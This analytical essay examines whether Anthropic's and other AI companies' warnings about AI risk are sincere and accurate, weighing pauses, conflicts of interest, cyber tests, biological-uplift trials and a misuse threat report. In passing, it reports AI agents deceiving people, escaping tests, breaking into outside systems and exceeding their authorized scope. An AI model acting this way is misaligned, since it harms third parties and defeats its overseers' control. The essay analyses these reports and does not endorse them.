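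The investor Gavin Baker made a different complaint in August, that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against data centres. Amodei replied that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). He thought a fairer criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises. Baker's complaint supports the case for sincerity, because Anthropic needs data centres and warnings that make them harder to build hurt its business.

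Amodei also said that a real cure for cancer would restore public trust, but a glossy, positive advertising campaign would not. Профиль's *Кризис доверия к ИИ исправит создание лекарства от рака, заявили в Anthropic* (2026), a Russian magazine report, adds that he considered it his duty to be honest about risks in the meantime. He expected the first signs of progress in biology within months and promised that the world would hear about any real achievement as loudly as possible. Anthropic announced its enzyme discovery five weeks later.

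Amodei made his strongest argument against silence in an interview on 13 September, which CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) covers. He said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, but that Anthropic never had. He therefore agrees with much of what the critics in the previous section say, but not with their applying it to Anthropic.

Diário de Notícias' *Líder da Anthropic acusa rivais de mentir sobre riscos da IA* reports that in the same interview he denied seeking regulatory capture and said strict rules hurt Anthropic by making it delay finished models. But when asked whether slowing down meant Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said no. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) explains that he wanted outsiders to evaluate each new generation thoroughly before its release. The slowdown he proposed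 would therefore hurt Anthropic less than the word suggests.

Clark emphasizes what developers see first. In WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), he said that agents deceiving people or escaping tests had been "all academic" until that year, when agents began doing so "in the wild". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could not have tested it beforehand without OpenAI's help. Clark also acknowledged a weakness in relying on companies for such news: "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

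He had answered the charge of selective disclosure a year earlier. In his 2025 speech he urged the public to force companies to share data on employment, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about misaligned systems. Two of these subjects could bring the companies lawsuits or blame. Anthropic could publish all of this voluntarily, but a company that does so alone gives its competitors and opposing lawyers an advantage, so it could sincerely prefer a rule that binds everyone.

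### People with less to gain

People with no AI products to sell are also worried, which suggests that the warnings are more than a sales technique. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, now warn the public too, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so.

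The survey is good evidence that a reasonable person can hold such fears without being paid to. It is much weaker evidence for any particular company statement, because it asked about AI in general and few respondents could have tested an unreleased Claude model.

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, and had seen unreleased models, before he resigned in September 2026. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his posts on X, in which he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

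Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, or became his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He had worked there for four months, not the three years that the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) suggests, and employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI, though it's hard to see how accusing OpenAI of recklessness would raise their value.

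Coxon's decision to resign when he did is good evidence that he believed what he said. His account is also evidence of what his colleagues believe. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate how worried their leaders are.

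Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of such a disaster in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Trent reports this in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) but treats talk of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so his agreement counts for less than Coxon's resignation.

Coxon's statements only partly support the company, however. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He thinks people at Anthropic are sincere but doesn't think that makes them safe. In his account, they understand the risks well and race anyway because they believe nobody else would be responsible.

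### What caution has cost the companies

Defenders also point to companies' actions. An action is a costly signal if it would be too expensive for the speaker to take if the speaker's claim were false. A company that privately thought its model harmless would have little reason to turn away paying customers, unless doing so was good publicity.

Anthropic restricted biology questions on Fable 5 and sent many of them to a less capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI also interrupted their reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week August pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

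OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Then Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

Neither company appears to have published what these acts cost, so the estimates in the table rely on three assumptions: the biology restrictions lost Anthropic 1 percent of its sales, each pause delayed a new model by the length of the pause, and the new model would have added 10 percent to the company's revenue. For Anthropic, the table uses annualized revenue of $65 billion, which Reuters attributed to a source in August. For OpenAI, it uses $40 billion in August and $70 billion in late September. The $70 billion figure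 comes from unnamed sources and may be wrong.

| Act in 2026 | How long it lasted | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts biology questions on Fable 5 | From June; loosened in August | $54 million a month |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks in August | $150 million in total |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks | Several weeks | $125 million a week |
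| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no end date announced at the time | $135 million a week |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | $580 million a month |

The two OpenAI entries for autumn overlap, so adding them together would count the overlap twice. The assumptions also affect the estimates more than the arithmetic does. A pause costs almost nothing if engineers use the time for other work and the model comes out on schedule, but it could cost far more than the figure in the table if a competitor gets ahead and keeps the customers.

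Even so, most of these sums are small for companies of this size. OpenAI was taking in about $110 million a day in August, so on these assumptions the two-week pause cost it less than two days' revenue. Its reported revenue rose steeply in the weeks that followed. A company could pay sums this small for the sake of its reputation without believing much of what it says about catastrophe.

The pauses are also weak evidence that the earlier warnings were sincere, because both companies stopped work only after their agents had reached outside systems without permission. A company that had never worried about AI would probably also stop work after its software broke into someone else's computers, if only out of concern about lawsuits and legislation. The pauses do show that the companies respond to accidents.

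OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is closer to foresight. But in internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope. Business customers would not want an agent that takes unauthorized actions, so OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to hold it back.

The biology restrictions are the best of these signals. Anthropic imposed them without waiting for a biological attack, and they annoyed scientists while the company was trying to win them as customers. They aren't perfect evidence either, because they also protect the company from blame and imply that its model is powerful. The loosening in August is ambiguous, since a sincere company would also want to fix filters that blocked harmless questions.

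Only one act has a reported price. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The contract also gives Accenture its own conflict of interest, because it has a reason not to upset a client that pays it so much.

Clark told NPR, in the interview WYSO carried, that Anthropic had slowed down "multiple times in our history". He didn't say what it had slowed, when, or for how long. Those details might make this the best evidence of sincerity, because a delay that nobody knew about would have earned the company no publicity.

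### The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pausing development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The company dropped this commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

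Critics of the argument from cost can cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop as strong evidence for their side. A company that makes such a promise gives up little until it has to keep it. Anthropic withdrew its promise about six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, the model it called too dangerous for general release, and only a few months before it filed for its share offering.

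Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Clark made the same point to NPR when he called the race "a collective action problem". In response to such arguments, Sacks said that companies worried about their unreleased models do not need anyone's permission to slow down.

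Sacks is right that Anthropic could stop, but Clark is also right that this alone would not stop OpenAI or Chinese developers. How much a pause would achieve depends partly on who is ahead. A pause by the leading company delays the most capable models, at least until a competitor catches up, while a pause by a company in third place changes little. The new policy seems to allow for this, since it leaves open the possibility of a pause when Anthropic has a significant lead. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

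Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. If it no longer expected to keep the promise, withdrawing it was more honest than leaving it in place. The company also paused some of its training in August, when the policy probably no longer required it to.

### A warning that an outside body tested

Sincere people can be wrong, so this view also needs evidence that the warnings are accurate. Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview are a useful case because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, could test them. The institute depends on companies for early access to their models, but it doesn't sell AI and had no shares to offer the public.

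The institute's results in April 2026 confirmed the general claim in Anthropic's warning, so anyone who had dismissed the warning as advertising would have been wrong about that claim. Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than the models the institute had tested before, and it could carry out long sequences of steps against a simulated company network with little help. In May the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which found that the newest models were improving faster than its earlier trend had predicted.

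The institute did not confirm everything Anthropic had said or implied. Its tests used simulated networks, which are easier to attack than well-run real ones, where security staff watch for intruders and respond. The tests could not establish that the model would succeed against a well-defended organization. They also didn't settle whether it was "superhuman", or whether giving it first to a few dozen chosen companies was the best way to protect everyone else, which is a policy question that no test of a model can answer.

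Профиль later reported that Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said in June that Mythos had broken into classified systems at the National Security Agency in hours rather than weeks. If accurate, this would resolve much of the doubt about how Mythos performs against real networks. But a politician's remark reported in the press is weaker evidence than a published test.

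One confirmed warning about hacking also doesn't vouch for Anthropic's warnings about biology, where outsiders have to run different and slower experiments.

### Why sincerity does not remove the conflict

Even if Amodei and Clark believe every word of their warnings, they have a conflict of interest by the definition from medicine, and it can distort what honest people conclude through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find justifications that seem reasonable to them. They search harder for evidence on one side and stop looking sooner when they like the answer. Because the justification seems sound, they don't feel they are deceiving anyone.

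People at an AI company can easily come to hold a convenient belief sincerely, but more strongly than the evidence supports. The belief that someone less careful will build the technology anyway is plausible, and it also allows people who fear AI to keep well-paid jobs building it. Coxon told Mills that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

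Motivated reasoning may affect the remedies that AI executives propose more than the risks they fear. In his September essay, Amodei asked American developers to slow down together. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he also asked for controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation. All three measures might reduce the danger, but they would also suit Anthropic, which would face weaker Chinese competition and fewer cheap copies of its models, and would not fall behind its American rivals by slowing down. A person who sincerely feared AI but owned no shares in Anthropic might propose the same measures, or might start with one that Anthropic would dislike.

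Amodei knows about this conflict of interest, though knowing about it doesn't remove the bias. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz, which thought the essay also read like a way of positioning his company.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In his newsletter, Karpf added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". That isn't quite fair, because Anthropic could reply that it needs the money to stay at the frontier, where it thinks a careful company does the most good. But a motivated reasoner would find this kind of justification, and neither Amodei nor anyone else can easily tell whether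 he would have found it convincing if he owned no shares. Karpf wants to stop relying on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared outside monitors at Anthropic to the regulators who oversee banks, and Karpf objected that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

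## Whether independent evidence supports the biological warnings

Governments would need to know about good evidence that an AI model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, even if Anthropic shared it only to raise its share price. A false warning would mislead people even if Amodei sincerely believed it.

Critics who think companies exaggerate would have a much stronger case if outsiders tested the models and found little danger. Anthropic's defenders would gain most if outsiders found the danger the company had described. Critics who complain about omissions would want to know whether Anthropic also published the results that made its warnings look weaker.

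Biological risks are harder to assess than hacking, as Semafor noted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). A tester can run a model on a simulated computer network and observe what it does, but nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Researchers instead use substitutes such as quizzes, written plans and routine laboratory tasks, each of which leaves something out.

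It also matters who paid for a test, who ran it and who could decide whether to publish the results. A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the best two can mislead doctors even if it reports both accurately. It is less obvious which result an AI company would prefer, since an alarming one can both advertise a model and delay its release.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's best-known test involved Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards off. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those from the group with Claude scored much higher and contained far fewer critical errors.

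Accounts of the trial usually put the improvement at 2.53-fold. This number compares average scores on the graders' marking scheme. It doesn't mean that people with Claude were 2.53 times as likely to make a weapon, because a plan can earn marks for most of its steps and still fail at one. The ratio also omits the internet group's score. An increase from 10 to 25 percent is 2.5-fold, and so is one from 38 to 95 percent, but only a score of 95 percent would suggest that beginners were writing nearly complete plans.

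In 2023 the research organisation RAND ran a similar experiment and found no significant difference between people with a language model and people with only the internet. Anthropic attributed the change to better models. That probably explains part of it, but RAND's participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to answer.

Anthropic has also run planning trials with trained biologists. It reported one, with 33 people who had PhD-level expertise, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Those who had a model's help scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. There is very little evidence about 2026 models, and Anthropic controlled every part of this trial.

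Claude's results on virology problems, where it overtook the experts within a year, are easier to trust because an outside group, SecureBio, designed the test and the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Other companies' models have also done well on similar material. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* mentions a study in which ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. But results vary from test to test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 percent on another set of protocol questions, compared with 54 percent for experts.

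In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the models had not crossed its threshold for helping people create new weapons, as opposed to copying known ones. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If Anthropic had only wanted to frighten people, it could have declared the threshold crossed. But the conclusion also suited its business, because crossing the threshold would probably have meant stricter and more expensive protections. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how close the decision was.

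### Why knowledge is not enough

A test question about an experiment describes what has gone wrong, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice the problem, work out what to ask and carry out the answer by hand. Much of what experienced biologists know is tacit, meaning that they can do it but find it hard to put into words. For instance, they may recognise by eye that a reaction is ready.

Even in tasks done at a computer, people don't get all the information a model can provide. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in 2026 that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, presumably because they asked poor questions or disbelieved correct answers.

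In 2024, Anthropic tried to measure practical skill in a pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It saw no sign that Claude helped. It also found that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Eight people are too few to establish either point. Still, Anthropic published a result that did not support its warnings, which counts a little against the view that it discloses selectively.

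In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that the tests were not strong evidence that an amateur could make a weapon, partly because the tests did not cover the physical obstacles. They still thought Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified. These conclusions are consistent, because Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule out serious help from the model.

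### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with dual-use laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet, on tasks that resembled parts of a virology laboratory's work. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which results belonged to which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded, both of which make it harder to exaggerate the results.

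Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

Such a result can't show that the models were useless. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the internet group's success rate.

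Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced a beginner's chances or more than doubled them. The study found some signs of a modest benefit, as people with models tended to get further through the tasks and seemed to gain most at growing cells, a routine laboratory skill.

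The trial therefore does not prove that the models are safe or that they are dangerous, but it makes strong claims about 2025 models hard to defend. If those models could have turned ordinary beginners into competent virologists, more than four of the 77 would have finished.

Newer models might do better. Anthropic now writes that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current ones. No one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, or any such trial with trained scientists, who may gain more because they already know how to use the equipment. A careful trial takes months to run and analyse, and companies release new models faster than that, so published trials will usually describe models that many people have stopped using.

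AI companies probably helped pay for this trial. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study of non-experts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. That description closely matches Hong and colleagues' trial. If the two are the same study, the companies helped fund the best evidence against the most alarming version of their own warnings, and the researchers published it.

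### Scientists' own tests of chatbots

Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, published in the New York Times in April 2026, describes conversations in which scientists asked commercial chatbots about biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared several of them. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin, ChatGPT explained how to spread biological material over a city, and Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming. Esvelt thought some other answers were too dangerous to share.

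Esvelt didn't need a company's permission to run these tests, and no company could prevent their publication. The tests suggest that the safeguards at the time let through material that a specialist thought they should block. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the chatbots' ideas for attacks "remarkably creative and realistic", according to Ynet.

The conversations are much weaker evidence of uplift. They had no comparison group, and the public saw only a selection. The instructions were not always accurate, and many would have required training to follow. Esvelt is also a professional genetic engineer, who knew enough biology to ask good questions and recognise a good answer. His expertise similarly limits what can be concluded from his striking demonstration in 2023, when he used ChatGPT's advice to gather the unassembled components of a deadly pathogen,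 which a colleague took to a White House meeting.

The danger may lie more with trained scientists than with beginners. Ynet reports that some specialists worried most about trained scientists who needed help with logistics. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a top-security US laboratory, said that a major problem for experienced people was often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. A trial that tests beginners on laboratory tasks would not detect that kind of help.

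The table sorts the main evidence by who controlled it.

| Evidence | Who paid | Who ran it | Who could decide to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trials with Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic, with experts grading the plans | Anthropic |
| Claude's virology results | Anthropic, for its own testing | Anthropic, using SecureBio's test | Anthropic |
| Laboratory trial of 153 novices | Probably AI companies and Sentinel Bio | Hong and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
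| Chatbot conversations | No sponsor reported | Esvelt and other scientists | The scientists and the New York Times |
| September 2026 threat report | Anthropic | Anthropic's investigators | Anthropic |

### The cases in the threat report

Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), offers a different kind of evidence because it covers what people did with Claude. It includes five cases in which scientists used the company's models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

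| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute | Later helped to edit research documents | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped for weeks with study design and data analysis | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
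| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the work aimed to weaken the virus |
| Venoms, mainly as a source of medicines | Helped to catalogue venom components and design variants | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

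Anthropic calls these people working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. It designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so the venom and toxin work passed through them. The cases therefore support the concern that trained researchers, some with state funding, use Claude for work that could serve either medicine or weapons. This differs from the concern behind the Opus 4 precautions.

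The cases show little about how much Claude helped. In the bird flu case, Anthropic itself thought the help was limited and mostly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but someone still has to do the experiments. None of the biological cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and said that some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported about 35 efforts "with potentially concerning activity" but left out that Anthropic considered most of them ordinary. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*,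 also used stronger language than the company. It referred to "several potential plots", although Anthropic had said it did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

The researchers' secrecy doesn't necessarily mean they intended harm. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain regions, but a scientist in one of those regions has to do that to use Claude at all, even to study malaria. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, not its rules on weapons.

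Other details look more suspicious. The platform the chikungunya researchers used sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague in progress reports. But filters that block harmless questions, as Fable 5's did until August, give honest scientists a reason to look for another model. A state programme may also keep its research confidential for ordinary reasons.

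Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. It was already preparing a trusted-user programme for Mythos 5.1, so the recommendation matched its product plans, though that doesn't make it bad advice. Esvelt had told Dance months earlier that the industry should share much more of its biological information only with approved users. But he has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, so his support isn't entirely independent.

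### How scientists and officials reacted

Two former US officials who reviewed the threat report before its release took it very seriously. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone had meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but that such work at a military institution was concerning.

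Academics were mostly calmer. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson collected many of their press comments in one of his weekly essays on risky research for Biosafety Now. According to Wain-Hobson, the biologist Kristian Andersen described the work as "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was "not possible to determine" whether it was related to a state weapons programme. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, did not think current chatbots had greatly changed the threat, though he said models specialising in biology might.

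Marc Eloit, a virologist who has retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that in every case he had seen, people could have achieved the same result without AI. He added that AI made the protocols accessible to more people and so increased the risk of misuse. Anthropic makes a similar argument, but the five cases don't illustrate it because they all involved working scientists.

Wain-Hobson thought the academics were far too relaxed about people who had hidden their identities. He is a longstanding critic of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, so the threat report helps his cause. Biologists who want the freedom to do such experiments have the opposite interest. Wain-Hobson quotes a worry, apparently Andersen's, that companies such as Anthropic "can decide" which research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Nobody elected Anthropic to regulate virology, so that objection holds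 even if the company judged all five cases correctly.

Wain-Hobson credits Esvelt with saying that the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack, but that experts were "very, very worried" about AI speeding up biology while trust in public health institutions declined. The words may instead be those of the physician Céline Gounder, who used the same phrase as a heading in *Anthropic report* (2026). The worry is as much about how well the United States could cope with an outbreak as about Claude. It is also compatible with Andersen's description, since basic research can be dangerous.

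Security specialists lean towards Anthropic's view of the risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The figure combines views of the present with forecasts, and some of the specialists may have formed their opinions partly from the companies' warnings. In August 2026, RAND, whose 2023 experiment had found no effect, published nine strategies for reducing the risk. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable.

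### What outsiders would need to see

The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint fairly describes the five cases, at least for the general public. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but Volz doesn't say whether they also saw the conversations behind it.

Koblentz said judging whether research belongs to a weapons programme would require looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence about the country's activities. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, partly because identifying scientists who may be innocent could put them at risk. It could still show the names and conversations to a few independent specialists who are bound to keep them confidential, and let them publish their conclusions without needing its approval.

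Those specialists would also need to know how Anthropic chose its examples. Finding five cases among ten suspicious accounts would be stronger evidence than finding five among ten thousand. It would help to know how many biologists in the same regions used Claude just as secretively for ordinary work.

Other AI companies could confirm part of Anthropic's account without exposing anyone. Anthropic says it shared its findings about the chikungunya platform with the affected developers, and one of them could say publicly whether it received the questions that Claude would have refused.

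### Which warnings the evidence supports

Strong evidence supports the warning that leading models contain a great deal of knowledge about dangerous biology. People outside the companies designed some of the tests, and models from several companies have done well on them. The UK AI Security Institute has also reported performance at or above expert level on some of this material.

The evidence that models help people write better plans is moderately good. Several trials support this conclusion, but Anthropic ran the most important ones and used models without safeguards, which most attackers would not have access to.

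The claim that a chatbot enables a beginner to make a biological weapon has little support so far. The best trial found no clear benefit from using one, although it could have missed a useful benefit and it tested models that are now old. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4 was more careful, and the trial doesn't contradict it. Citing Anthropic as having shown that a person with a laptop can start a pandemic exaggerates what the company said.

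The claim that models help trained scientists do dangerous work is more plausible. Anthropic's trial with biologists and the opinions of weapons specialists both suggest it is true, but without a laboratory trial, nobody can say how large the effect is.

The threat report is reasonably good evidence that scientists in regions Anthropic blocks are using Claude for dual-use research and trying to hide it. Inventing the cases would have been a considerable risk for Anthropic, because it says it shared findings with government authorities and with competitors who could contradict it. How worrying the research is remains a matter of judgement, and Anthropic made that judgement alone. The cases do not show that anyone used Claude to build a weapon, and Anthropic has not said they do.

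## Whether the laboratory should have been disclosed, and whether disclosure helps

Readers have to take much of Anthropic's biological evidence on trust, so it matters whether they know what the company has at stake in biology. Medical journals, securities law, biosafety rules and AI law each provide a standard for deciding whether Anthropic should have disclosed its laboratory.

### Medical journals

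The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors publishes a disclosure form that many medical journals use. Authors list whoever supported the paper, along with any payments, patents, board seats, shares and similar interests from the previous three years that relate to its subject. The committee interprets "related" broadly, so someone who writes about how common high blood pressure is should list ties to the makers of blood pressure drugs, even if the paper mentions no drug. Authors in doubt should list the interest, and listing it does not imply bias.

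If Anthropic's staff wrote a journal article about AI and biological weapons, they would need to disclose their shares, and ideally the company's sales to drug developers, because new rules on AI in biology could affect both. Whether they would need to disclose the laboratory is less clear, because the form covers an author's ties to organizations, and a scientist at a drug company names the employer without listing its buildings. Still, the committee's advice for doubtful cases is a reason to add a sentence about it.

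Anthropic was not required to use the form, since it published its warnings on its own website. But a company that wants people to read its threat reports as research could adopt the same practice with almost no effort.

### Securities law

Under US securities law, the main question is whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

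A company doesn't have to announce every material fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. For example, it could be a half-truth for a company with its own laboratory to say that it sent its experiments to outside firms. Anthropic made a similar statement in August, when it credited two outside firms with testing its protein designs, but no one has shown that the credit was wrong.

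A prospectus has to meet a stricter standard. The company must describe its business and the main risks to it. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

The laboratory was probably too small to be material to Anthropic's finances. thezvi notes that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. No one has reported the laboratory's cost, but a hypothetical $100 million would be less than 0.1 percent of that total. Investors had more reason to care about the whole biology programme. RedState's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) reports that life sciences is among Anthropic's biggest investments by headcount and resources.

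Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October, more than five weeks after Reuters and TechCrunch reported on the laboratory. By then, mentioning the laboratory in the prospectus would hardly have changed what investors knew.

The share offering may also explain a small part of the earlier silence. US law restricts publicity that could excite investors before a company files its prospectus, though a company may keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly gives its customers. A cautious lawyer might have advised against announcing a new laboratory after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June. This would be only a small part of the explanation, because Anthropic announced plenty of other biology news that summer.

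### Biosafety rules

No general federal law requires a private company to announce a BSL-1 or BSL-2 laboratory, or to have outsiders review its work. The main federal rules on genetic engineering come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and apply to institutions that receive NIH money for such research. Those institutions must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members, and since June 2025 they have had to publish its meeting minutes. Much low-risk work does not need the committee's approval.

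Companies without NIH money can follow these rules voluntarily, and many do. Some cities, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, require private laboratories to follow them. It is unclear whether Anthropic's laboratory has a biosafety committee. A university doing similar work with NIH money would have one, and the public could read its minutes.

Several other rules apply no matter who pays for the research, but a company can comply with all of them without telling the public anything. Anyone who keeps a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list, which includes the Nipah virus, must normally register with the government and accept inspections. The Nipah surface protein in Anthropic's August project is not on the list, and the company says its laboratory handles no human pathogens. Workplace safety rules cover staff who handle human blood and some human cells, and California has extra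 rules for pathogens that spread through the air.

The US government has mostly controlled gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, through conditions on its funding. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to plan controls on such research done without federal money. In September 2026 Gounder still saw gaps in the federal rules for risky research, and wrote that there were "no legal guardrails" against potentially nefarious uses of AI in biology. According to RedState, Anthropic says it does no gain-of-function or coronavirus work. If that is true, even a strict new policy might not apply to its laboratory.

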